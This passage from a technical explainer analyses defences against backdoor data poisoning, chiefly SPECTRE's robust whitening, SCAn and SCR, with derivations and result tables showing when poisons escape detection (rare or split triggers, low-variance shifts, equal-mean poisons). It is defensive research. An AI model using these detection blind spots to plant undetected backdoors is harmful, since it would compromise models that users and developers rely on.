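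Under the same measure, the error of the ordinary covariance C is ε(1−ε)ρ², which grows without limit as the poisons move further out. The error bound for the robust estimate does not depend on where the poisons are, so distant poisons keep most of their signature after robust whitening.

### SPECTRE and its ablation

SPECTRE centres the representations of the examples with the suspected target label. It projects them onto their top k singular vectors, because 5,000 examples are far too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance with the filter, whitens the data and gives each example an outlier score that combines several directions. Removal and retraining work as in plain scoring.

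Hayase and colleagues compared their robust covariance estimate with the true clean covariance, which they could compute because they had planted the poisons themselves. In the attack with 500 poisons and three trigger pixels, where the unwhitened plots showed no separation, whitening with the true clean covariance separated the poisons along the top direction. The poisons were still separable after whitening with the robust estimate instead.

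Hayase and colleagues tested the estimate more directly with an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. For 18 attacks, they kept SPECTRE's dimension reduction and outlier score but either left out the whitening or whitened by the ordinary covariance. In the table below, the "altered" clean-label attack uses slightly changed deer images, and the "generated" one uses hard-to-classify images produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN).

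| Attack | Poisons | Removed, no whitening | Removed, sample whitening | Removed, robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, split | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One striped pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two striped patterns, split | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two striped patterns, split | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
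| Clean-label, altered | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Clean-label, altered | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label, generated | 250 | 246 | 239 | 250 |
| Clean-label, generated | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Robust whitening removed at least 98% of the poisons in each of the 18 attacks. Of all 5,250 poisons, the version without whitening removed 54%, sample whitening 78% and robust whitening 99%.

Sample whitening beat no whitening in eleven attacks, tied in five and lost in two, which is much better than the counterexample would suggest. This is likely because the counterexample relies on the top direction alone, which is meaningless after sample whitening, whereas SPECTRE's outlier score also counts distance in the other directions. Masking limits how far out the poisons' mean can lie, but individual poisons can still score highly if they vary widely around that mean. Hayase and colleagues report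 such a spread for the attack with 500 one-pixel poisons.

The results do not confirm the masking formula in detail. In the one-pixel attack, sample whitening removed 94% of 500 poisons, 81% of 250 and 41% of 125. The formula might suggest the opposite trend, because its ceiling on D² is lower when poisons are more common. The filter also discards more of the class when there are more poisons, 13.6% with 500 and 3.7% with 125, and the networks may have learned a larger shift from more examples. The ablation does not separate these effects.

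Whitening of either kind made little difference in several of the larger clean-label attacks. All three versions of SPECTRE removed all 250 poisons when these were altered images, and 246, 239 and 250 of them when they were generated images. Scoring by the top singular vector alone had caught only 47 of the 250 generated images, so most of the improvement there came from SPECTRE's components other than whitening. Robust whitening helped most against rare or split triggers.

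These results date from 2021 and come from the method's own developers, who gave SPECTRE the true number of poisons.

### Estimating the covariance from trusted data

A defender who has examples known to be clean can avoid masking without a robust estimator, because poison hasn't affected the ordinary covariance of those examples. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in Bera, a defence for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. Bera looks for triggers in the robot's inputs at test time rather than poisons in a training set, but it also has to describe how clean data varies.

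Bera takes its reference data from about a fifth of the episodes in which the robot completed its task, assuming that no trigger was active in them. It computes the mean and covariance of the final-layer representations of all image patches in those episodes. It then flags any new patch whose squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold set from clean data or from a normal model. It treats a flagged patch as part of a trigger only if the patch also receives unusual attention in the model's deeper layers.

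Bera adds a ridge, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to the covariance to make its inverse stable. A ridge is harmless if it is small compared with the clean variance in every direction that matters, but a larger one makes poisons in low-variance directions harder to detect. In case A, a ridge of 1 raises the variances from 100 and 1 to 101 and 2, which reduces ρ² from 36 to 18. The ridge also makes the distance depend on the scale of the activations, whereas pure Mahalanobis distance does not depend on it.

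Yang and colleagues assume a trusted set of 30 clean examples per class. The covariance of 30 points has variance in at most 29 directions, so in a space with more than 29 dimensions the matrix has no inverse. With a trusted set this small, the defender must reduce the dimension further, add a ridge, or pool several classes and assume that they share a covariance. SPECTRE avoids this problem by using the thousands of examples in the suspect class itself, but it assumes that the clean ones are roughly normally distributed.

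The trusted examples must also be clean. If one of the 30 is a poison, the masking formula applies to the reference set with ε = 1/30. In any space where the covariance has an inverse, other poisons at the same point then have a squared Mahalanobis distance of at most 29 from the reference mean, however far they are from the clean examples.

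## How much of the condition survives with few examples and many dimensions?

Wang and colleagues' guarantee for scoring after robust whitening requires a sample thousands of times larger than a real class. SPECTRE works with about 5,000 examples because it first reduces the representations from 4,096 dimensions to at most about a hundred. The defender can then estimate the covariance, but SPECTRE chooses the dimensions by their raw variance, so part of the Euclidean condition applies again.

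### The sample-size gap

Wang and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of d²/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poison share. With a poison share of 5%, that is about 29 million examples for 60 dimensions and 134 billion for all 4,096. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they give only a sense of scale. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean examples.

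The factor d² arises because a covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d+1)/2 separate entries to estimate, which is 1,830 for 60 dimensions and 8.4 million for 4,096. The robust estimate alone needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, or 1.4 million for 60 dimensions at a poison share ε of 5%. The remaining factor of 1/ε comes from the alignment step, which requires the measured covariances of both groups to be close to the true ones when only a share ε of the examples are poisoned.

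A sharper proof might lower these numbers, but it probably wouldn't reduce their dependence on d. Hayase and colleagues cite a lower bound suggesting that no fast algorithm can work with fewer than about d^1.99 examples, though algorithms whose running time grows exponentially with d need only on the order of d. For 60 dimensions, d² is 3,600, which is fewer examples than a CIFAR-10 class contains, but for 4,096 dimensions it is about 17 million.

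The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the method can still work on much less data. Wang and colleagues' experiments have 50 clients in each round and run the SPECTRE baselines in 32 dimensions. With 15% of the clients malicious, d²/ε³ would be about 300,000. Pairing off the clients, as SPECTRE's estimator does with examples, would leave 25 differences, and their covariance matrix would have no inverse in 32 dimensions. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what makes detection easy or hard than about whether a particular defence will work.

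### Projection brings back a Euclidean condition

SPECTRE projects the class's representations onto their top k singular vectors and does everything else in those k dimensions. Since singular vectors are ranked by variance in raw units, SPECTRE can discard a low-variance direction before whitening can amplify it.

Suppose the shift lies along a principal axis with clean variance s², and the poisons have the same covariance as the clean examples. The shift raises the variance on that axis to s² + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². Since ‖Δ‖ is ρ times s here, this equals s²(1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²). If λ_k is the k-th largest variance among the other axes, the projection keeps the shift when

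s²(1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²) > λ_k.

For k = 1 this is the alignment condition for plain scoring. A larger k makes it easier to meet, because the clean variance along the shift is compared with that of the k-th noisiest axis instead of the noisiest one. With ρ = 6, the clean variance along the shift must be at least 37% of λ_k at a poison share of 5%, and at least 74% at a share of 1%. Rare poisons can therefore be detected only if their shift lies along a direction almost as noisy as the last one kept, and the defender needs a larger k to find them.

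Projection can lower ρ but never raise it. In the earlier 50-dimensional example, the class has variance 2.7 along the quiet axis and 95 along each of the 49 noisy ones. Any k up to 49 therefore discards the only axis that separates the poisons, and even a perfect covariance estimate can't recover it. When the shift is not along a principal axis, the loss can be partial. For the slanted shift of (6, 3), keeping only the noisy axis lowers ρ from 3.1 to 0.6.

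Wang and colleagues describe the projection as a way to save computation that is "less critical" for the filter's performance. It does save computation, because a direct implementation of the robust filter stores a table with d⁴ entries, which is 13 million for 60 dimensions and 280 trillion for 4,096. (Hayase and colleagues avoid storing the table.) But their experiments show that the choice of k can determine whether the filter finds any poison.

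### No single k works

SPECTRE needed k to be at least 85 against an attack with 31 poisons split between two pixels. Against 500 clean-label poisons made by a generative network, it needed k to be at most 55 and could fail completely at k = 60, so no fixed value works for both attacks.

The need for many dimensions in the 31-poison attack fits the condition above, because so few poisons add little variance, and splitting the trigger divides that variance further. Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures at large k to heavy tails. In the lower-variance directions, the clean representations have more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Because the robust estimator treats extreme values as a sign of contamination, it may discard clean examples and underestimate the clean variance there. The number of unknowns also grows quickly with k, and at k = 100 the covariance matrix has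 5,050 separate entries, about as many as there are examples in the class.

They compared two fixed values of k with the best value for each attack, which they could find only because they knew which examples were poisoned, and with an automatic rule:

| Choice of k | Poisons removed, average over attacks | Poisons removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Best for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |
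| Automatic rule | 98.2% | 87.1% |

The automatic rule does almost as well as the best choice. Its worst result, 87.1%, is 27 out of 31, so it probably comes from an attack with 31 poisons. But the comparison can't include every attack in the paper, because SPECTRE with the same rule removed none of 31 poisons split between three pixels.

### How the rule chooses k

For each candidate k, the rule does the following:

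1. Run SPECTRE in k dimensions and set aside the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the examples that are left.
3. Whiten the whole class by that covariance, including the examples set aside.
4. Average the outlier scores over the class.

The defender then uses the k with the highest average.

This uses masking to test whether step 1 removed the poisons. If it did, the covariance in step 2 is nearly clean, so the poisons lie far out in step 3 and raise the average. If step 1 missed them, they inflate the covariance and look ordinary. In case A, the whitened variance along the quiet axis would be about 2.7 after a successful removal and about 1 after a failed one.

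The contrast is weaker when there are few poisons. Setting aside extreme examples lowers the variance of the rest, so the average rises somewhat even when every example is clean. In the two-pixel attack with 31 poisons, the averages for different values of k range only from roughly 1.2 to 1.6.

Hayase and colleagues use the same average to find the target label. They run the rule on every class and pick the class with the highest average, which was the right one in every attack with a success rate above 33%. But the procedure always returns a label, so a defender can't use it alone to establish that the data are clean.

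They also tried robust PCA instead of the ordinary projection to estimate the directions in which the clean examples vary most, but it brought no improvement. In principle it could even make detection worse, because it would remove the poisons' contribution to the variance, which helps a direction in which clean examples vary little to rank among the top k.

### How many poisons turn the vector?

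Once the data are in k dimensions, sampling noise sets a further limit, because the measured clean variances scatter around 1 even after whitening by the exact Σ. *Inference for Spiked Eigenstructure under Generalized Covariance and Correlation Models* (2024) notes that the sample covariance matrix is no longer consistent when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. With 60 dimensions, 5,000 examples and no poison, the largest measured variance is about 1.23, and the top singular vector points in a random direction.

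Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out how large a true variance has to be to show up above this noise. They consider n examples in k dimensions, where all but a few of the true variances equal 1. The largest measured variance separates from the others only if some true variance exceeds 1 + √(k/n). For whitened data with a single shifted group, the variance along the shift is 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ², so the condition is

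ε(1−ε)ρ² > √(k/n).

The left-hand side is the signature strength, which could be arbitrarily small in an infinite sample.

Baik and colleagues proved the result for complex-valued normal data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Bloemendal and Virág (2010) proved the conjecture in *Limits of spiked random matrices I* for real data with one raised variance, the case needed here. The threshold is an approximation for a poisoned class because both results describe the limit as k and n grow together, and because the class is a mixture of two groups instead of a single normal distribution.

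For k = 60 and n = 5,000, √(k/n) is 0.11. With ρ = 6, the poison share has to exceed 0.11/36, or about 0.3%, which is 15 poisoned examples.

Crossing the threshold doesn't align the vector at once. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes what Johnstone and Paul call eigenvector inconsistency: if the dimensions grow in proportion to the examples, the leading measured eigenvector can keep a fixed angle to the true one however much data arrives. Writing θ for the signature strength, the squared cosine of that angle approaches

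(1 − k/(nθ²)) / (1 + k/(nθ)).

With 30 poisons, twice the minimum, the vector is still 33 degrees away from the shift. With 250 it is 6 degrees away.

The next table shows what would happen without the projection if the defender knew the clean covariance in all 4,096 dimensions. It assumes 5,000 examples in total.

| | k = 60 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest measured variance with no poison | 1.23 | 3.63 |
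| Signature strength needed | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Poisons needed at ρ = 6 | 15 | about 130 |
| ρ needed at a 5% poison share | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| ρ needed at a 1% poison share | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Angle between vector and shift, ρ = 6, 5% poison | 6° | 46° |

So projection would help even a defender who had no covariance to estimate, provided that it kept the shift.

Fifteen poisons is an optimistic figure because the defender has to estimate Σ. SPECTRE's estimator works with about 2,600 paired differences. With that many normal points in 60 dimensions, sampling noise alone makes the measured variances range from about 0.72 to 1.33, even if the true variance is 1 in every direction. These errors are larger than the signature of 15 poisons, and whitening with the estimate carries them into the data.

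Hayase and colleagues tested very small attacks, with trucks labelled as deer in the pixel and stripe attacks:

| Attack | Removed, of 62 poisons | Removed, of 31 | Removed, of 15 | Attack success with 31, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 59 | 30 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Two pixels, split | 59 | 25 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Three pixels, split | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| One striped pattern | 62 | 28 | 0 | 32% |
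| Two striped patterns, split | 61 | 0 | 0 | 5.7% |
| Clean-label, altered | 62 | 31 | 0 | 5.1% |
| Clean-label, generated | 62 | 0 | 0 | 2.2% |

Detection breaks down somewhere between 62 and 15 poisons, which roughly matches the threshold for ρ = 6. The split-trigger results are also consistent with that threshold. SPECTRE found 30 of 31 poisons when they all shared one trigger pixel, but none when the 31 were divided among three pixels, with about ten for each.

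This agreement is suggestive at best. The paper doesn't report ρ for these attacks, k varied between them, and SPECTRE doesn't score by the top direction alone. With 15 poisons, the filter discards only 22 examples, so it catches a poison only if that poison scores higher than nearly the whole class.

The limit mattered little in these attacks, because 15 poisons never gave a success rate above 2%. The striped pattern came closest to causing a problem, reaching a 32% success rate with 31 poisons. An attack that worked with fewer examples could fall below the threshold.

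### A group can stand apart when its members do not

Even when ρ is large, a single poison may not look unusual. Whether it does depends heavily on the number of dimensions.

After whitening by Σ, the squared distance of a clean example from the clean mean is a sum of k squared coordinates, each averaging 1. For normal data, this sum has mean k and standard deviation √(2k). Poisoned examples with the same covariance have an average squared distance of k + ρ², which is 36 higher than the clean average when ρ = 6. That difference is 3.3 clean standard deviations at k = 60, where the standard deviation is 11, but only 0.4 at k = 4,096, where it is 91.

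Suppose the poison share is 5% and the defender removes the 7.5% of examples with the largest squared distances. This catches about 82% of the poisons at k = 60 but about 14% at k = 4,096, because directions other than the shift add only noise to the distance. Scoring examples only along the shift would catch nearly all of the poisons in both cases, since they are still six standard deviations of the clean data away in that direction.

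*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) describes the same difficulty for outliers in general. Each outlier can have an ordinary length and ordinary distances to its neighbours even when the outliers together shift the mean and covariance. A detector that examines points one at a time will miss them. The top singular vector depends on the whole class, so it can reveal a small bias that many points share.

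But the top vector describes only one direction, and poisons can differ from clean examples in several. Dong and colleagues give the example of outliers split among many perpendicular directions, which a filter using the top vector has to find one at a time.

### Combining the directions

Dong and colleagues' quantum entropy score falls between using total distance and using only the top direction. It sums an example's squared coordinates along all the singular vectors, with more weight on directions where the whole class varies more. In SPECTRE's version, a direction whose variance exceeds 1 by x gets weight exp(βx/x_max), where x_max is the excess along the top direction and β is a setting. The weights maximise a combination of variance and an entropy measure from quantum physics, which is higher when the weight is spread over many directions. At β = 0 all the weights are equal and the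 score is the squared distance divided by k. As β grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top singular vector. Dong and colleagues recommend β = 4, which worked well on synthetic data, word representations and images with artificial dead pixels, and Hayase and colleagues use it throughout. The top direction then has e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with variance 1. In 60 dimensions, if only one direction has any excess, that direction gets 48% of the total weight.

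The compromise reduces separation only slightly when the shift lies in one direction. For ρ = 6 and k = 60, the shift raises a poison's average score by about 25 standard deviations of the clean scores, almost the same as with the top direction alone. With squared distance, the increase is 3.3 standard deviations.

Hayase and colleagues compared the scores after robust whitening. The table gives the number of poisons left after filtering.

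| Attack | Poisons | Squared distance (β = 0) | Intermediate score (β = 4) | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, split | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, split | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The three-pixel attack behaves as the calculation for single points suggests. Its few poisons vary strongly in one direction and little in the others. Squared distance gives every direction the same weight, so noise from the other directions dilutes the useful one. It misses 22 of the 62 poisons, while using the top direction alone misses five.

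With 500 one-pixel poisons, the order reverses. These poisons vary widely in many directions, even after whitening, and the top singular vector is 35.7 degrees from their mean shift. Some of them fall among the clean examples along that vector but are far out in other directions, so squared distance catches all but three.

The two-pixel attack lies between these extremes, and neither simple score does well. Hayase and colleagues' plots of a larger two-pixel attack show the poisons in several clusters after whitening, so a single direction may work better for some clusters than for others. The intermediate score failed to remove 30 of the 250 poisons, but their full results list only 13 remaining for the same kind of attack. They don't explain the difference.

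Wang and colleagues' theorem analyses the top-direction score, which did worst in two of these three attacks. The 500-poison result doesn't contradict the theorem, because these poisons badly violate its assumption that poisons vary less than the clean examples in every whitened direction. The alignment inequality from the proof, g² ≥ ρ² − ξ/(1−ε), allows the vector to be 35.7 degrees off only if ρ is at most about 1.8√ξ, where √ξ is the poisons' largest standard deviation after whitening. The poisons' mean shift is therefore less than twice that standard deviation, ignoring errors in the covariance estimate.

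## Which poisons does Mahalanobis separation miss, and which clean examples does it flag?

Mahalanobis separation compares two means, using one covariance matrix for all the clean examples. It is zero for poisons that have the same mean as the clean examples, even if their spread is much wider or narrower. It can also mislead when a clean class contains several groups, because the single covariance matrix combines the spread within each group with the distance between groups.

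### Three ways for two groups to differ

Two normal distributions can be almost completely separate in only three ways, as Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustly Learning any Clusterable Mixture of Gaussians*. For a clean and a poisoned group, at least one of these must hold:

- **Mean.** In some direction, the distance between the two means is large compared with the standard deviation of each group.
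- **Variance along one direction.** In some direction, one group has many times the variance of the other.
- **Covariance as a whole.** After whitening by the clean covariance, the poisons' covariance P is far from the identity, so the Frobenius norm ‖I − P‖_F is large. No single direction needs to show much difference.

If the two covariances are equal, only the first condition is possible, and it is equivalent to a large ρ. If they differ, a large ρ may not satisfy the first condition, because the poisons may be widely spread. With ρ = 6 and a poison standard deviation of 6 along the shift, about 16% of the poisons lie within two clean standard deviations of the clean mean. The 500 one-pixel poisons of Hayase and colleagues are a partial example, since their mean shift was less than twice their largest standard deviation.

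*Outlier-Robust Clustering of Non-Spherical Mixtures* (Bakshi and Kothari, 2020) uses the same three conditions and gives an example of the third. Both groups have mean zero, and one has slightly more variance in every direction, by an amount proportional to 1/√d. Suppose the poisons have 13% more variance than the clean examples in each of 4,096 whitened directions. If 5% of the class is poisoned, its variance is less than 1% above normal in every direction, so the top singular vector does not reveal the poisons. But the small differences add up across directions, and the poisons' squared distance from the mean is on average six clean standard deviations above the clean average. In 60 dimensions, the same 13% gives only 0.7 standard deviations. SPECTRE's projection would therefore lose this signal, but without the projection, a class of 5,000 examples is too small to estimate the covariance.

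*Robustly Clustering a Mixture of Gaussians* (2019) points out that earlier robust clustering algorithms needed a minimum gap between means that depended on the largest variance in any direction. Brubaker and Vempala's parallel pancakes illustrate this limitation.

The newer algorithms are not practical defences. The number of examples they need grows as a power of d, and in Diakonikolas and colleagues' theorem the exponent depends on the smallest group's share of the examples. Bakshi and Kothari state their main theorem for groups of equal size. Both results show that groups with the same mean can be separable, but not that a defender could separate them using only the examples in one CIFAR-10 class.

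### More spread is easier to see than less

If poisons share the clean mean but have six times the clean standard deviation along one whitened direction, ρ is zero. At a poison share of 5%, the class variance along that direction is 2.75, almost the same as the 2.71 in case A, so the top singular vector aligns with it. The filter removes about 73% of the poisons, whereas in case A it removes nearly all of them. The remaining 27% lie among the clean examples, near the centre. No other score could do better for normal data, because when two groups have the same mean and differ in variance along one direction, squared distance from the mean along that direction already ranks examples by how likely they are to be poisoned.

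Reduced variance has the opposite effect on every score discussed so far. Suppose the poisons share the clean mean and have half the clean variance in each of 60 directions. The class variance falls to 0.975 in every direction, so the poisons do not change the direction of the top singular vector. Total squared distance averages 30 for the poisons and 60 for the clean examples, so removing the 7.5% of examples with the largest distances catches essentially no poisons. The quantum entropy score misses them too, because it also favours large distances.

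In this example, a detector can catch the poisons by looking for examples that are too close to the mean as well as too far from it. Removing the closest 7.5% would catch about 97% of the poisons. This works only because the poisons vary less than clean examples along many directions. If they had a sixth of the clean standard deviation along just one direction, removing the closest 7.5% along it would catch about 35%.

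A defender can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means by adding the products of pairs of coordinates to the data. *Robustly Clustering a Mixture of Gaussians* does this by applying its condition for means to the matrices xxᵀ. Diakonikolas and colleagues also use quadratic functions in their proof, chosen according to the difference between the two covariances, to show that a set of points mixes two groups. Beatrix, a detector that Yang and colleagues compare with SCR, looks for products of activations that are abnormal compared with those of clean examples. In their tests it found 81% of poisons on average on CIFAR-10 but only 37% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It is unclear from the published figures whether the missed poisons had ordinary products or Beatrix estimated the clean products badly.

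### When one class contains several groups

Suppose half the birds in a class are in flight and half are on branches. Along one axis, the groups have means of −10 and 10, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the whole clean class is then 1 + 10² = 101, so its standard deviation is about 10.

Poisons at 0, in the empty space between the groups, are ten within-group standard deviations from either group, yet ρ is zero because they sit exactly at the clean mean. Poisons at 16 are six standard deviations beyond the nearer group, but ρ is only 1.6. A better estimate of the clean covariance would not help, since these values already use the exact one. The error comes from treating two separate groups as one wide group.

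A small clean group can be flagged instead of the poisons. Suppose a class of birds is 92% a main clean group, 5% poisons and 3% clean birds of an unusual kind. The poisons lie six standard deviations from the main group, and the unusual birds lie ten standard deviations from it in a perpendicular direction. A robust estimator treats both small groups as possible contamination, so suppose it recovers the covariance of the main group. After whitening, the unusual birds add about 2.9 to the variance along their direction, while the poisons add only 1.7 along theirs. The top singular vector therefore points towards the unusual birds, and removing 7.5% of the class discards all of the unusual birds and fewer than a tenth of the poisons.

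Whitening with the true clean covariance, which includes the unusual birds, would shrink the variance along their direction, and the top singular vector would point toward the poisons instead. A robust estimator cannot distinguish the two groups from the points alone, because a rare clean group and a poisoned group can have the same shape.

### Borrowing information from other classes or clean examples

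SCAn, the detector introduced in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), splits a representation into a part for the class and a part for the variation within it, such as pose. It assumes that the second part has the same covariance in every class, so it doesn't estimate a separate covariance for each one. It then uses a statistical test to determine whether one group or two would better explain each class.

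Sharing one covariance across classes reduces masking. If only one of ten equally large classes contains poison, the error that the mean shift introduces into the pooled covariance is a tenth as large. In case A, the error along the quiet axis would fall from 1.71 to 0.17. Pooling also gives the defender many more examples for estimating the covariance.

The assumption is risky when one class varies differently from the others. If flying and perched birds were 20 units apart along some axis, and the other nine of the ten classes had a variance of 1 along it, the pooled variance would be 11. The two groups of birds would then be six pooled standard deviations apart, and a two-group test could easily report the clean class as poisoned. *Demon in the Variant* also acknowledges that SCAn needs some clean data, although 1% of the training set was enough in an attack with up to eight triggers.

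SCR, the 2026 method of Yang and colleagues, builds a separate clean baseline for every example:

1. Approximate the example's representation by a weighted average of trusted clean examples from the same class, choosing the weights to fit that example.
2. Subtract the approximation and keep the remainder, called the residual.
3. In each class, fit two groups to the residuals, one centred at zero and the other shifted.
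4. Select the classes whose shift is exceptionally long compared with the shifts in other classes.
5. In those classes, flag examples whose residuals lie far enough along the shift, using the clean examples to set the cutoff.

SCR measures residuals in Euclidean distance and assumes equal variance in all directions, so it relies on the first two steps to remove clean variation that whitening would only rescale. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the mean of the clean examples instead of a fitted average, detection fell from above 99% on all three datasets to 91% on CIFAR-10, 77% on CIFAR-100 and 44% on Tiny ImageNet. A plain Euclidean shift was therefore often enough for detection on CIFAR-10, but much less often on the other two.

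In the example with two groups of birds, SCR should leave a clear residual for poisons at 16, which is outside the range of the clean examples. But it can reproduce a poison at 0 by averaging a bird at −10 and one at 10, which leaves no residual along that axis. SCR can still flag rare clean groups, too. With 30 clean examples per class, there is a 40% chance that none comes from a group that makes up 3% of the class. That group would then have a shared residual much like a poisoned group's.

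The fourth step, which compares classes, prevents some of these false alarms. Without it, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of clean images, because fitting a shift to a clean class picks up ordinary structure in that class. With it, SCR flagged no images on the three unpoisoned datasets. But comparing classes works only if the poisoned class stands out, and Yang and colleagues assume a single target class.

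Strong clean features also interfere with methods that examine a trained model without its training data. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, penalise a detector for searching along a class's own clean features. In their simplified linear model, this reduces the detection statistic of every clean class to zero and leaves only the part of the trigger outside the span of the clean examples. The linear argument also implies that nothing of the trigger is left once the clean examples span the whole space. The practical method uses a small clean set and penalises searching along clean features instead of forbidding it.

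### How SPECTRE, SCAn and SCR compare

Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks, each with a success rate above 80%. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons, while SCAn and SCR had to identify the target class but received 30 clean images per class. The rates are averages over ten runs.

Each cell below gives the percentage of poisons found, then the percentage of clean images flagged across the whole dataset. The poison shares are calculated from the poisoning rates and class sizes, assuming mislabelled poisons come from other classes. "Missed" means SCAn did not identify the poisoned class.

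| CIFAR-10 attack | Poison share of target class | SPECTRE | SCAn | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 9% | 94.8 / 0.05 | missed | 98.2 / 1.02 |
| Blended (faint overlaid pattern) | 9% | 99.8 / 0.00 | 96.4 / 0.00 | 100 / 1.12 |
| BPP (reduced colour depth) | 9% | 98.0 / 0.02 | missed | 100 / 0.56 |
| FTrojan (altered frequencies) | 33% | 95.3 / 0.25 | 100 / 0.00 | 100 / 2.12 |
| SSBA (different trigger per image) | 33% | 80.4 / 1.03 | 95.9 / 0.00 | 100 / 1.37 |
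| Adap-Blend (designed to blend in) | 9% | 83.4 / 0.17 | missed | 98.6 / 3.57 |
| TaCT (works on chosen classes only) | 17% | 91.8 / 0.17 | missed | 99.8 / 5.94 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 33% | 53.6 / 2.44 | 90.0 / 0.00 | 99.9 / 1.37 |
| BAAT (clean-label, altered attribute) | 10% | 97.0 / 0.00 | missed | 100 / 2.44 |
| COMBAT (clean-label, learned trigger) | 50% | 37.5 / 32.90 | 97.6 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.74 |
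| LC (clean-label, altered images) | 10% | 100 / 0.00 | missed | 100 / 1.52 |
| SIG (clean-label, wave pattern) | 10% | 99.8 / 0.00 | missed | 100 / 1.72 |

The false-positive rate printed for SPECTRE against COMBAT is probably a misprint for 3.29%. At the printed rate, SPECTRE would have flagged more than 15,000 clean images, three times as many as the class contains. With the correction, its average false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.6% instead of 3.1%.

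SPECTRE found an average of 96% of the poisons in the eight attacks where they made up 17% or less of the class, and 67% in the other four. SCAn identified the poisoned class in all four attacks with a high poison share but in only one of the other eight. Whenever it identified the class, it found at least 90% of the poisons, so its failures came from the test for choosing a class. The results don't show whether the test was too insensitive or the shared covariance estimate was poor. On CIFAR-10, SCAn had 300 clean images, or 0.6% of the training set, which is less than the 1% mentioned in *Demon in the Variant*.

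The BAAT result also shows that overlap in a two-dimensional plot does not rule out detection. SPECTRE found 97% of the poisons even though the clean and poisoned images overlap when plotted along the top two principal components.

Poisons make up a much larger share of the target class in the datasets with more classes. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500 training images per class, so poisoning even 1% of all the images adds 500 poisons to the target class in CIFAR-100 and 1,000 in Tiny ImageNet.

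| Dataset and attack | Poison share of target class | SPECTRE | SCAn | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 83% | 82.8 / 0.90 | 95.6 / 0.00 | 99.4 / 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, Blended | 50% | 20.2 / 0.81 | 99.6 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, BPP | 50% | 93.0 / 0.07 | 98.8 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, FTrojan | 83% | 81.7 / 0.96 | 99.8 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, SSBA | 83% | 82.9 / 0.90 | 99.6 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.44 |
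| CIFAR-100, Adap-Blend | 50% | 17.2 / 0.84 | missed | 99.8 / 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, TaCT | 33% | 85.2 / 0.07 | missed | 100 / 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 50% | 27.2 / 0.74 | 99.8 / 0.00 | 99.6 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, BAAT | 10% | 100 / 0.00 | missed | 100 / 0.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 67% | 50.8 / 0.50 | 99.8 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 67% | 50.8 / 0.50 | 96.7 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.17 |
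| Tiny ImageNet, BPP | 67% | 82.0 / 0.18 | 99.8 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet, FTrojan | 91% | 90.7 / 0.49 | 100 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SSBA | 67% | 67.6 / 0.33 | 97.1 / 0.00 | 99.9 / 0.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Adap-Blend | 38% | 56.0 / 0.13 | missed | 98.7 / 0.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet, TaCT | 29% | 89.0 / 0.02 | missed | 100 / 0.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 67% | 67.9 / 0.32 | 98.2 / 0.00 | 99.7 / 0.01 |
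| Tiny ImageNet, BAAT | 50% | 40.4 / 0.15 | missed | 100 / 0.27 |

The published rates imply that SPECTRE flagged exactly as many images as there were poisons. Picking that many images at random from the target class would, on average, find a fraction of the poisons equal to their share of the class. SPECTRE's 83% detection rate for BadNets on CIFAR-100 is therefore no better than guessing.

Some of SPECTRE's results are far worse than guessing. In the BadNets and Blended attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the target class contains 1,000 poisons and 500 clean images, and SPECTRE flags 1,000 of these 1,500 images. Because only 500 are clean, at least 500 of the flagged images must be poisons, so the detection rate can't fall below 50%. SPECTRE scored 50.8%, which means it flagged almost every clean image.

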